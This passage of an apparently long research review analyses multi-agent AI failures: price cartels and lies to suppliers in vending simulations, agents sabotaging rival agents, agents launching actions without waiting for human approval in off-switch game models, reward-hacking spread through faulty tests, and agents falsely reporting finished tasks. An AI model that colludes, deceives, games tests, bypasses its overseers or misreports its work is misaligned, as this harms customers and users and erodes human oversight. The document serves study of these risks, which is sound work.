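Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate, so becoming more popular did not always require more falsehood. The results also depended on the simulated audience. When El and Zou repeated the experiment with audience members defined by age, income and similar facts instead of detailed personas, misrepresentation and populism still rose, by an average of 18.0% and 19.3%. But election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell by 5.7%.

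The gain in persuasion carried over to real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). El and Zou did not train a model on human choices, though, and they point out that real customers may know enough to penalise invented claims.

### Did competition cause the dishonesty?

El and Zou attribute the dishonesty to competition, but their design cannot separate the effect of competition from the effect of pleasing an audience. During training, each model's messages competed only against other messages from the same model. A company with no rivals could do the same by testing two advertisements and keeping the more popular one. The audience's preference would still be a poor proxy for an honest, persuasive message, so most of this evidence concerns a proxy failure that one agent can produce alone.

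A better test would be to train one group of models against independent rivals and another on audience ratings of single messages. If the first group became more dishonest after the same amount of training, rivalry would be a likely cause. A third group, trained on messages picked at random, would show how much of the change came from the extra training itself. El and Zou compare their trained models only with the untrained ones and with each other.

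Competition may still explain why companies would choose this kind of training. If one seller gains customers by training on popularity, its rivals have a reason to do the same. The experiment makes it more plausible that a seller would gain customers this way, but it does not test whether rivals would follow.

Whether the result counts as a proxy failure also depends on the company's goal. Audience approval is a faulty proxy if the company wants honest sales. If it cares only about revenue, the training worked, and the harm comes from a conflict between the company's interests and its customers'.

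### Vending-Bench Arena

The testing company Andon Labs makes separate agents compete in Vending-Bench Arena. In the company's original test, one agent runs a simulated vending machine business for a year. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* explains that this includes ordering stock, setting prices and negotiating with suppliers. In the Arena, several agents run machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another. The prompt also includes a threat to shut down underperforming agents, according to *Andon Labs*, a digest of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview. An agent therefore has a reason to hold its rivals back as well as to make money.

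Inc. reported that Claude Opus 4.6 colluded on prices and deceived other players. Anderson adds that Claude models also threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. In its system card for the later Opus 4.8, Anthropic attributed this behaviour to training that taught business skills and resistance to hostile agents. It left this training out of Opus 4.8, and Anderson writes that the behaviours then disappeared.

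Andon Labs, which ran the tests, found a smaller improvement. Its *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the model still joined price cartels, though less than earlier models did, and that it was more honest but performed worse.

The misconduct returned with Claude Fable 5. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that the model falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor had offered a lower price, and that it planned to make a rival dependent on it for stock so that it could control the rival's prices. In an Arena contest with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, only Fable 5 initiated price collusion. According to NeuronFeed, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8.

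Anthropic's explanation is plausible, but comparing models does not prove it, because successive models usually differ in many ways. Removing the suspect training did not eliminate cartels. If Fable 5 was also trained without it, that training cannot be the only cause. If Anthropic put it back, the relapse supports the explanation.

Other companies' models collude too. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a July 2026 contest in which GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. GPT-5.6 Sol finished first with about $7,400, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200, according to TechFeed. One contest is too little evidence to say that it won because it broke the deal.

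The lies and the cartels are different kinds of failure. Lying to a supplier is a single-agent proxy failure if the owner wants honest profit but measures only the bank balance, because an agent can lie without having any rivals. Joining a cartel requires other sellers, and it is an interaction-driven proxy failure if the owner wants lawful profit, because a measure that excluded illegal earnings would remove the reason to join. An owner who wants money by any means has no proxy problem, and the conflict is between the owner and the customers.

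### When every seller succeeds and buyers lose

Sellers can keep prices high without agreeing to. Suppose two sellers buy a product for $10 and charge $20 for it. They split 100 customers a day, so each earns $500. If one cuts its price to $19, it attracts every customer and earns $900 that day. If the other matches the cut the next day, each then earns $450 a day. The first seller gained $400 but now earns $50 a day less than before the cut, so the gain is gone after eight more days. If the rival's program matches the price within an hour, the gain is gone after another eight hours, so fast pricing programs can make undercutting unprofitable.

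In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed that simple programs can learn to collude by trial and error. They put Q-learning programs in a simulated market where the programs could not communicate and were not instructed to collude. The programs learned to charge more than the competitive price. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its own price in response, and both then gradually returned to high prices.

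Stephanie Assad and colleagues found signs of the same thing in a real market, German petrol stations. Where two stations competed, profit margins rose if both adopted pricing software but not if only one did. This evidence is indirect because the researchers inferred which stations used the software from sudden changes in their pricing.

Language models can collude much faster. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game in which three to eight agents paid the same wholesale price of 10 and each tried to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public listings board.

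Identical prices alone don't prove collusion. Sellers with the same costs would also match prices in a fiercely competitive market, but at close to 10. The report describes the silent price matching as collusion but doesn't give the prices, the profits or the number of runs. The evidence from the private channel is stronger because the agents stated what they were doing.

Anthropic suggests that such agents collude easily because copies of the same model tend to make the same choices. This similarity can also hurt them. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, Anthropic's agents all defected at the same time and reduced their own rewards. Agents built on different models might behave differently, as GPT-5.6 Sol did when it undercut the price it had proposed.

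Successful collusion is a conflict between objectives that are each accurate, but it may still cause a proxy failure for a regulator. Having eight independent sellers who exchange no messages would normally suggest a competitive market, but these signs become less reliable if the sellers use programs that respond to one another's prices.

### Measuring collusion within a team

Agents can also collude inside a team that is supposed to share one goal. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) introduces an audit for this. Its agents divide up software tasks, transfer hospital patients or schedule meetings. Each task has a known formula for the team's total reward, so the researchers can calculate how far a result falls short of the best possible one.

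They also measure how much each agent could have gained by changing only its own action, which they call its regret. If two suspected colluders could each have gained 1 point and the other agents 4 points each, the suspects have done better relative to their options, and their "coalition advantage" is the difference of 3. Another language model reads the agents' messages and rates the signs of collusion from 0 to 5.

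Nakamura and colleagues gave two agents a private channel and compared the results with those of a team that had only a public one. They tested 19 models:

| Instructions to the pair | Models whose coalition advantage rose | Models whose message rating rose by at least 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Work for the team | 11 of 19 | 2 of 19 |
| Maximise the pair's joint reward | 15 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

The researchers describe the first row as evidence that most models collude without being told to. The count is weak evidence for this because it includes any increase, however small. If the channel had no effect and each model was equally likely to go up or down, 11 or more would go up about a third of the time. The channel also gave the pair an extra way to coordinate, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't separate its effect from that of secrecy. In their example of a message from an uninstructed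 agent, the agent suggests that the two avoid duplicating work, which is ordinary teamwork.

The audit makes a stronger case for checking agents' actions as well as their messages. Some agents planned to collude but did not follow through, while others gained an advantage without saying anything suspicious. Position also mattered in the hospital task, where groups that included the agent in charge of shared resources achieved their aims more reliably than groups of ordinary departments.

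When the researchers tell a pair of agents to put its own reward first, any harm to the team comes from a conflict between the pair's objective and the team's, both of which are accurate. The team's reward formula is correct by definition, so COLOSSEUM can detect agents that depart from the team's objective but not agents that pursue a faulty one.

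## Do well-behaved agents add up to a well-behaved group?

Well-behaved agents do not necessarily make a well-behaved group. A team of agents can produce work that its members would refuse to produce alone, even if they all serve the same client and face no competition.

### Teams that share a goal

*AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares teams of language-model agents with single agents on 12 tasks. In ten, a simulated consulting firm wrote a business plan for a client. Managers, specialists and interns exchanged emails, and one agent wrote the final proposal. In the other two, a project manager divided a programming job among several coders. In the consulting tasks, the single agent received the same list of roles and acted out the team's discussion by itself, so the roles alone cannot explain the difference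 between its results and the team's.

The researchers based each consulting task on a case in which a US federal agency had penalised companies. In one task, a bank wants to raise its profit on consumer loans by 25%. Its most profitable customers are often poorer households and members of minority groups who refinance repeatedly or pay late fees. Claude Opus 4.1, working alone, refused to target these customers and suggested helping them improve their finances. A team of Opus 4.1 agents proposed finding customers in low-income areas, offering them automatic refinancing, and preparing documents to defend the scheme to regulators. According to the researchers' summary, *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, the single agent scored 0.1 for business value and 1.0 for ethics on this task, while the team scored 0.8 and 0.35, on scales from 0 to 1.

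Across the ten consulting tasks, Opus 4.1 teams scored 2.92 points lower on ethics than single agents, on a scale from 1 to 7. Single agents refused more often, and refusals score very high on ethics, but this accounts for only about a fifth of the gap. Without refusals, the gap was still 2.27 points.

Seven language models from several companies graded the proposals. As a check, the researchers asked crowdworkers to rate 74 proposals without telling them which system had written each one. On an ethics scale from 0 to 1, people gave single agents' proposals an average of 0.72 and teams' proposals 0.38, while the language models gave 0.85 and 0.42. The gap was slightly smaller in the human ratings but still large. Only one person rated each proposal, so it is unclear how much raters would agree with each other.

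The two programming tasks did not need graders. One was to recommend 50 news articles that would attract many views while keeping misinformation below 5%. The other was to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one. On the news task, Opus 4.1 teams scored 0.14 lower on ethics and 0.09 higher on business, on scales from 0 to 1. On the sepsis task, they scored 0.15 lower on ethics and 0.16 higher on business.

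The results varied a great deal between models:

| Model | Teams compared with single agents |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Much lower ethics scores and much higher business scores |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Lower ethics scores, most clearly when prompts told agents to ignore ethics |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Ethics gap of about 0.3 points out of 7 in consulting, almost none for sepsis, and little change for news |
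| GPT-4.1 | No clear ethics gap, because single agents also scored low |
| GPT-5-mini | Often worse for business, because agents failed to send or format emails correctly |

The word "can" in the summary's title is therefore more accurate than "are" in the paper's title. Most of the gap seen in Opus 4.1 was gone in Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released only three months later. Shen and colleagues suspect that extra safety training narrowed the gap, but they could not test this. Opus 4.5, the newest model in the study, is now a year old.

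### How the teams went wrong

Dividing the work left some agents with a narrow view of it. Agents that searched the web or projected revenue usually did their part, while agents that considered the whole request were more likely to object. Other agents often ignored these objections or stopped emailing the agents that raised them. Some agents that recognised a problem added a caveat to the plan instead of rejecting it.

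This makes a team less likely to refuse than its members. Suppose each of five agents independently refuses a request 60% of the time, and the team goes ahead if at least one is willing. The team then refuses only when all five do, about 8% of the time (0.6⁵). A real team also needs a willing agent to write the proposal, but that agent hears mostly from other agents that have agreed to take part.

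In one run of the news task, one agent wrote in the team's documentation that the system would minimise misinformation, but another had written code that ranked articles higher if they were more likely to be false. Misinformation made up 88% of the team's recommendations, compared with 20% for a single agent. Ranking articles this way would make sense for a list that fact-checkers were going to review, so the coder may have misunderstood what the list was for. This run is better evidence of poor communication than of a willingness to promote false articles to get more views.

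Peer review did not reliably catch such mistakes. Each coder needed another coder's approval, but reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve the work without checking whether it conflicted with their own work. In one run, a coder with no instructions about misinformation devised a strategy that maximised it. The reviewer had written a more balanced ranking method but approved the strategy anyway.

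Reorganising the teams also had little effect on ethics compared with the share of agents whose prompts told them to ignore it. Shen and colleagues generated 90 versions of the consulting firm, with 3 to 16 agents and different hierarchies and rules about who could email whom. They suggest adding agents that monitor the others, or rules that apply to the whole organisation, but did not test these ideas.

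The experiment also exaggerates the conflict between business and ethics. The researchers instructed the business graders to mark a proposal down if it replaced the client's problem with a more ethical one, so a principled refusal was bound to score badly. They also made false articles more popular in the news task, and set goals for both programming tasks that no system could fully meet. The results show which goal a team tends to favour when it has to choose, but not how often teams face that choice in real work.

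For the consulting teams, both the proxy and the interaction were at fault. Each specialist treated finishing its own part as a proxy for producing a good proposal, which is a poor proxy when nobody is responsible for the whole proposal. Opus 4.1 rarely neglected the whole proposal when it worked alone, so the interaction contributed too. In the 88% run, the interaction was mainly at fault. The team had an accurate measure, the share of false articles, and a limit of 5%, but nobody made sure that the finished system stayed within that limit.

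Keeping agents apart can reduce clashes without making them a better team. Anthropic asked groups of up to 80 agents to build a fantasy game together in 12 hours. Agents built on two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, edited the same files but often abandoned their changes when these conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. The share of accepted changes would therefore have been a misleading measure of teamwork, since it rose sharply even though these agents hardly worked together. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high acceptance rate with a fair amount of shared work, and the games were bad with every model.

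### Agents that accept correction

An agent is corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. In 2017, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled this with the off-switch game, in which an agent can act immediately, wait for a person's decision, or switch itself off. Suppose an action is equally likely to be worth 10 or −8. Acting immediately is worth 1 on average. If the agent waits for a person who knows the true value and always decides correctly, it gets 10 half the time and 0 otherwise, for an average of 5, so its uncertainty gives it a reason to wait.

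People also make mistakes, and the model allows for them. The person approves an action worth u with probability

e^(u/β) / (e^(u/β) + 1)

where a higher β means more mistakes. Suppose the agent's estimate of the value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². Waiting is then at least as good as the alternatives only if

|μ| ≤ σ² / (2β)

If σ² and β are both 1, the agent waits when it expects a value between −0.5 and 0.5. Outside that range, it is confident enough to follow its own judgement rather than the person's.

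*The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) adds a second agent to the off-switch game. In the paper, an agent is individually corrigible if it would wait when the other agent is off. A group is corrigible if all agents waiting is an equilibrium and no agent would rather not wait in any equilibrium. The agents and the person all receive the same payoff, but the agents can disagree about what it will be.

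Let u₁ and u₂ be the values of the two actions taken separately, and f(u₁, u₂) their value together. If f is simply u₁ + u₂, individually corrigible agents always form a corrigible group, however many there are. Without this condition, two agents can each be corrigible alone but not together. If the second agent acts, the first one's own action adds

z = f(u₁, u₂) − u₂

and the first agent waits only if z passes the single-agent test. For example, with σ² and β still equal to 1, an agent that expects its action to be worth 0.4 will wait. If taking both actions brings a bonus of 0.15, the agent expects to add 0.55 when the other acts, so it no longer waits.

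Agrawal and colleagues give the example of two agents that each control an advertising campaign for the same firm. A human manager can approve or block a campaign if its agent waits. If both campaigns run, the first gets 40% of the budget and the second gets 60%. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's to be worth −0.48. Alone, each would wait, although only just (0.49 against 0.48). When both are active, they expect these results, with the first agent's estimate listed first:

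| | Second agent launches | Second agent waits |
|---|---|---|
| First agent launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 |
| First agent waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 |

The first agent does better by launching whether or not the second does, and once the first launches, the second does better by launching too. Both therefore bypass the manager, although each would expect a better result if both waited. An agent that waits lets the manager run only the other campaign, which the waiting agent expects to lose money.

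The example also works with a margin wider than 0.01. By the rule for z, both launching remains an equilibrium as long as each agent expects more than 0.3 from its own campaign and expects the other's to fall below zero by the same margin. But the failure depends on a fallible manager. If the manager always chose the best available option, waiting could never be the worse choice by either agent's estimate.

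Agents can also stop waiting for human approval because they don't trust each other. An earlier version of the paper by Agrawal and colleagues describes two countries whose AI systems detect the same cyber threat. If both systems wait for approval, each country gets a payoff of 6. If both act, each gets 3. If only one acts, its country gets 4 and the other gets 2. Each system therefore does best by doing what it expects the other to do.

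The fault in both examples lies in the interaction rather than in a proxy. Both advertising agents want the firm to profit and disagree only about which campaign will be profitable. Perfect estimates would not restore human control, because an agent that was certain would have no reason to consult a fallible manager. In the two-country example, the payoffs are already accurate, but the systems lack trust.

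This result shows that such failures are possible but does not measure how common they are. The agents in the model choose simultaneously, cannot communicate and never update their beliefs. Real agents could tell each other that they intend to wait, although they might lie. A language model may also accept correction because it was trained to, rather than because it has calculated that waiting is the better choice. Agrawal and colleagues knew of only one earlier study of the question, *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025). It analysed two-player games in which agents can ask a human for supervision, including one between a defending agent and an adversary.

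### Sharing a limited resource

Agents can affect one another without sharing a project. In one experiment, Anthropic asked agents to manage queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity. The agents had no other way to coordinate, and soon set up programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

An agent can sensibly ask more often to get a free slot sooner, but when every agent does this, the requests use up the capacity the agents are competing for. As with the shared server in Huang and colleagues' experiment, this is a proxy failure only if one operator owns all the agents and wants as many jobs done as possible. Otherwise, it is mainly a conflict of interests. The figures show a great deal of wasted effort but not how much work was lost, because Anthropic does not say how many jobs an orderly queue would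 have completed.

In 2024, Giorgio Piatti and colleagues built a test called GovSim to see whether groups of language models could preserve a shared renewable resource, and most could not. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) asked when depletion begins and whether the agents could have avoided it.

In their simulation, four copies of a model each manage one user's electricity. Each user needs 10 kilowatt-hours (kWh) at night and has 7.25 kWh to spare during the day, which the agent can store in a private battery or contribute to a shared reserve. If every agent stores all of it, each user is still 2.75 kWh short at night, or 11 kWh in total. An agent can request energy from the reserve or cut part of the user's demand. If the reserve runs short, the user falls back on the public grid.

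The reserve holds up to 60 kWh and starts half full. Each day it replenishes by

r × S × (1 − S/K)

where S is the energy in the reserve, K is its capacity and r is the regeneration rate. Replenishment is highest when the reserve is half full and stops when it is empty. Heavy use also wears down the capacity. The researchers varied r so that peak replenishment was above, equal to or below the users' combined need of 11 kWh.

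Each agent had instructions to keep its own user's electricity running for as long as the simulation lasted. The prompt warned that drawing heavily on the reserve could reduce everyone's future supply, but did not ask agents to cooperate or preserve it. Agents could see the reserve's level and expected replenishment, but could not communicate or see what the others had taken. A run lasted 24 rounds, which the agents did not know. The table gives the average shortfall below the half-full level over ten runs, where 0 means that the reserve never ended a night below that level and 1 would mean that it was always empty:

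| Model | Peak 13.75 kWh | Peak 11 kWh | Peak 10 kWh | Peak 9.17 kWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0 | 0 | 0.132 | 0.394 |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 0 | 0.005 | 0.241 | 0.455 |
| Grok-4.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.355 | 0.576 |

All three models preserved the reserve when replenishment could cover the users' needs and drained it when replenishment fell short. In the harshest condition, the reserve was practically empty at the end of at least one night in 29 of 30 runs. More than 93% of the fallback electricity was used in the second half of the run.

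A small excess in use is enough to drain the reserve because a lower reserve replenishes more slowly. If the users took 11 kWh a night in the harshest condition, the reserve would fall from 30 kWh to 28.2 after one round, 19.7 after five and 8.5 after eight, and would be empty after ten, ignoring wear and contributions. Cutting total use by 1.83 kWh a night, less than half a kWh per user, would have kept it at 30. The real groups lasted longer, first emptying the reserve after 14 to 20 rounds on average.

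The researchers also calculated that self-interested users who valued service in the next round at 95% of service now would preserve the reserve in every condition. At 90%, they would drain it about as badly as the language models did. Selfishness alone does not explain the result, because patient selfish agents would have done better. The calculation is only a rough guide, since it considers simple fixed strategies and assumes the rounds never end. More reasoning reduced Gemini's shortfall from 0.455 to 0.102 but made no clear difference to GPT or Grok.

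As in Manheim's threshold model, the harm begins when combined use passes a fixed limit. Manheim's agents share a goal and see only their own contributions, so showing them the total would solve the problem. But the electricity agents kept drawing on the reserve even though they could see it falling. Better information about a shared resource is not enough to prevent the harm if agents give too little weight to the resource's future.

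The proxy probably caused the failure in this experiment, because the agents seem to have used electricity now as a stand-in for electricity over the whole run. It is less clear whether the interaction between agents also contributed. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues did not test a single language model controlling all four users, and a short-sighted model might have drained the reserve by itself. They acknowledge that poor planning, a weak understanding of replenishment and a failure to coordinate could each produce the same pattern.

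### Incompatible instructions

Sometimes agents cannot all do what they have been told. Anthropic told three copies of a model to rewrite the same software, each in a different programming language. None knew about the others at first. It ran 120 four-hour episodes per model and recorded how the conflict ended.

With every model tested, agents quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage the others' work. Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended with one agent forcing the others out or with no settlement. In other episodes, all but one agent gave up. Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98% of episodes. In many of the truces across the models, agents apologised, undid their sabotage, and asked a person to decide.

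The truce figure overstates how peaceful Mythos 5 was, because in some episodes one Mythos 5 agent shut the others out before reversing this and making peace. Anthropic concludes that more capable agents are not necessarily better at coordinating and can take forceful action faster.

A truce is also an imperfect measure of whether the users got what they wanted. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents held a contest to see which programming language ran fastest. One agent, working in Rust, looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The losers conceded and abandoned their users' instructions. These episodes ended peacefully, but the agents settled the matter among themselves, and the users may have chosen their languages for reasons other than speed.

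Both the proxy and the interaction contributed to the sabotage. Each agent treated the literal instruction as everything its user wanted, although few users would want their agent to wreck a colleague's work. This gap between instruction and intent does little harm when an agent works alone, and an agent that understood its user better would have stopped to ask. But the disagreement about the language would remain even if every agent understood its user perfectly, because the users' instructions conflict.

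### When copies make the same mistake

Similarity may have helped copies of a model collude on prices, and agents also make similar choices when they have many more options. In an early version of Anthropic's game-building experiment, 18 of 30 agents independently gave their branch of the code the same name. In a writing workshop with no set topic, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked a group of agents to each build something impressive, more than half chose one of two kinds of program. Agents with similar projects ran into similar problems, although they could have warned one another.

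This similarity can turn one agent's error into a failure of the whole system. Suppose ten agents each have a 5% chance of making a mistake, and the system can survive up to three mistakes at once. If the agents err independently, four or more will be wrong about once in 1,000 times. If they are copies that always make the same choice, all ten will be wrong one time in 20. The average number of mistakes is the same in both cases, but the copies are about 50 times as likely to bring the system down. Testing a single agent wouldn't reveal this difference, because its error rate is 5% either way.

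Similarity also makes it easier for a group to cross a threshold. In Manheim's model, the safe total is 100. Ten copies that all choose 11 exceed it, but five agents that choose 9 and five that choose 11 reach exactly 100, the best possible result. The job queue may have failed partly because the agents all adopted much the same tactic.

Copies can fail together without communicating or influencing one another, unlike agents that pick up cheating from a teammate. But their similarity is sometimes useful. In Hammond and colleagues' ambulance simulation, it helped the drivers that had not been trained on different rules. Similar choices help when agents need a common convention and hurt when they need to spread out.

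Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more than those in its experiments, because they will have different histories and not all of them will be Claude models. Its experiments don't measure how much variety would be enough, and neither does the electricity study, because every group in it was four copies of the same model.

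## Do false information and cheating spread between agents?

False information and cheating can both spread, because an agent often has to rely on other agents to learn what is true and what work is acceptable. How far they spread depends on the model, how much agents see of one another's work, and whether a bad example appears to have succeeded.

### Whom should an agent believe?

Anthropic tested a present-day form of input spoofing. A listener agent made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, about a world it could not see. Four scripted scouts each reported to it on part of that world. One scout lied at a fixed rate about things that mattered to the decision. The reports overlapped, so the listener could in principle identify the liar when honest scouts contradicted it. Anthropic did not warn the listener that any scout might be unreliable.

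As the scout lied more often, accuracy fell to about 62% for the Sonnet models but stayed near 85% for Mythos 5. This is an interaction-driven proxy failure because it requires both a scout that lies and a listener that can't see the routes for itself and must rely on the scout's reports.

Anthropic also ran a "hidden profile" test, in which the danger is too little trust. Four agents discuss two options, such as two job candidates, and then vote. The facts they all know favour the wrong option, and each decisive fact is known to only one agent. Suppose all four know the same three strengths of candidate A, and each also knows a different strength of candidate B. Each agent then prefers A, although together they know four strengths of B and only three of A.

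Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups built on other models were right only 17–36% of the time, worse than a coin toss, although a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. No agent had to lie for this to happen. The group treated agreement as a proxy for good evidence, but its members agreed largely because they had started from the same facts.

Making agents more or less trusting in general cannot fix both problems. Suppose a listener accepts a lone dissenting report with probability t. The listener is then right with probability 1 − t if the dissenter is lying and t if the dissenter has the decisive fact. When both situations are equally common, the listener is right half the time, whatever t is.

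Researchers can already adjust this kind of general trust. *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that a simple prior belief can shift an agent anywhere between readily accepting what other agents tell it and never accepting it. The paper suggests using this to protect agents from misinformation. But an agent that never accepts what others tell it would also ignore a true correction, and the paper warns that a false consensus may be hard to correct once agents have reached it.

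Agents therefore have to base trust on the circumstances. A lying scout contradicts what other scouts have observed, whereas the decisive fact in a hidden profile may contradict only the conclusion others have drawn. An agent that notices this difference can do well on both tests, as Mythos 5 did. Anthropic compares this with courts, which discount testimony from interested parties but protect a lone witness. Agents do not yet have similar institutions, or reputations they could lose by lying.

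### What happened among live agents

Agents also pass on bad information and habits outside such controlled tests. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, including Manheim, gave six agents email accounts, chat channels and control of their own computers. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers used the agents and tried to make them fail. Agents passed unsafe practices to other agents and shared defamatory claims. Some also reported finishing tasks they had not finished, which would have misled a colleague or owner who used those reports as a proxy for progress.

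Agents also used the same channels to share useful knowledge and coordinate their response to a suspicious request. People started most of the agents' actions, and the set-up did not follow the software's security recommendations. Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that such failures can happen, not to estimate how often they do.

### From one cheat to many

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six commercial models and 20,111 agents to measure how often agents adopt one another's cheating. Vaid preregistered the design and analysis of each experiment.

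Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test. For example, a program might have to add two numbers, but a test expects 2 + 3 to equal 6. Correct code fails this test, and an agent can pass it only by cheating, such as by writing an exception for that one sum. The instructions forbade this and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task as specified. In teams, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code, which usually labelled each submission as accepted or rejected.

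| Situation | Share that cheated | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Team's first round, with an empty record | 33% | 7% of agents working alone |
| A teammate's accepted cheat in the record | 94% | 4% with only honest work in the record |
| A cheat in the record that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% | – |
| New problem, after seeing an accepted cheat on an earlier one | 70% | 32% after an empty record |
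| Network of 256 agents, with a cheating neighbour | 44% | 2% with no cheating neighbour |

Vaid calls the cheating in the first row spontaneous because the agents had no example to copy. But it depended heavily on one sentence in the team's instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When Vaid gave this sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. Only 4 of 68 team agents cheated when they had an empty record and weren't given the sentence. Most of this first-round cheating was therefore ordinary single-agent reward hacking that did not require teammates.

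The 94% figure also needs care. It comes from teams that produced their own records, and cheats probably appeared more often on problems where cheating was easy or tempting. Comparing it with the 7% for lone agents also mixes the effect of seeing a cheat with the effect of the sentence about acceptance. A later experiment gives a cleaner measure, because Vaid controlled how many accepted cheats each agent saw:

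| Model | No cheats | One cheat | Three cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

A single accepted cheat was enough to cause most of the increase. The extra cheating is an interaction-driven proxy failure because it would disappear without the teammate's example or if the tests accepted only correct code.

*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) found that code review reduced the number of cheats in finished work, but rejecting a cheat did not always stop other agents from cheating. The AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated too. When an automatic check supplied the "rejected" label, most agents copied the cheat. Separate reviewers also sometimes rejected honest solutions.

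Cheating carried over to a new problem mainly within the same conversation. When fresh agents took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated, compared with 32% when the first agent had seen an empty record.

### Cheating in large networks

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent worked on one problem for several rounds and could see the previous code of six neighbours, without labels. In each network, Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that always submitted honest code. On one problem, when the planted honest agents stayed silent, the share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later.

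Copying the planted cheater cannot explain most of that first 11%. Each network had 191 agents that were not planted, and at most six of them could see the planted cheater. If all six had copied it, only 3% would have cheated.

A separate experiment suggests that seeing honest work fail can also lead agents to cheat. When agents saw code from six honest teammates, all of which had failed the faulty test, 14% cheated, compared with none when the record was empty. Such failures may have started some of the cheating, which neighbours could then copy.

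Cheating also depended heavily on the task. On a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated (Vaid counts each agent once per round), even though these networks had a planted cheater too, so all the contagion in this experiment comes from one programming problem. The gap between 44% and 2% is also not a purely causal estimate, because Vaid controlled exposure to cheating only for the planted cheater's neighbours.

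### Why a shared record spreads cheating

A shared record makes one agent's exploit available to every agent that reads it. It can also make the exploit seem acceptable. Vaid's experiments suggest that both effects matter.

The sentence about acceptance made lone agents cheat even when they had no code to copy, which suggests that they took it as permission. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed an acceptance and penalised the cheater reduced copying from 96% to 68%, which supports the same explanation. Agents also often cited the acceptance in their written reasoning, but such reasoning can leave out the real cause of a model's behaviour.

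Vaid also looked for signs inside the small open model Llama-3.1-8B that it treated cheating as permitted. A detector trained on the model's internal activity scored 0 when an agent worked alone and 1 when it had been told that cheating was allowed. The score was 0.49 for agents that saw an accepted cheat and 0.35 for those that saw the same cheat without a label. The margins of error overlap, so this is weak evidence.

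Other results suggest that agents mainly needed to know how to cheat. Showing agents working alone a cheat that worked, without saying where it came from, raised cheating from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60. Telling them that it was a teammate's accepted work made no further difference. In a team experiment, 81 of 84 agents copied an accepted cheat, and 74 of 84 still copied it when Vaid removed the labels but kept the sentence about acceptance.

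Telling agents that the test was faulty reduced cheating by GPT-4.1 from 86% to 44%, but reduced cheating by GPT-5.6 Luna only from 95% to 81%. Many Luna agents still tried to pass a test they had been told was faulty.

### How general are these results?

The headline rates mostly reflect GPT-5.6 Luna, which accounted for 16,129 of the 20,111 agents. Every OpenAI model that Vaid tested cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat, and so did two small open models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

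This does not mean Claude models are generally immune. Hu and colleagues trained small models in a setting that rewarded cheating, then showed the code those models wrote to other models. After seeing five examples from one of these sources, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 74% of its submissions and the later Claude Opus 5 in 16%, while GPT-5.5 almost never did. With examples from a different source, the rate for Opus 4.7 was only 15%. A low rate can also mean that a model could not use the method, but this cannot explain Opus 5.5's result, because Opus 5.5 identified and reported the fault.

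Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Those experiments show what happens after an agent cheats, but not how often a first cheat occurs in real use. That frequency matters less for large groups, where even a rare first cheat is likely to occur somewhere.

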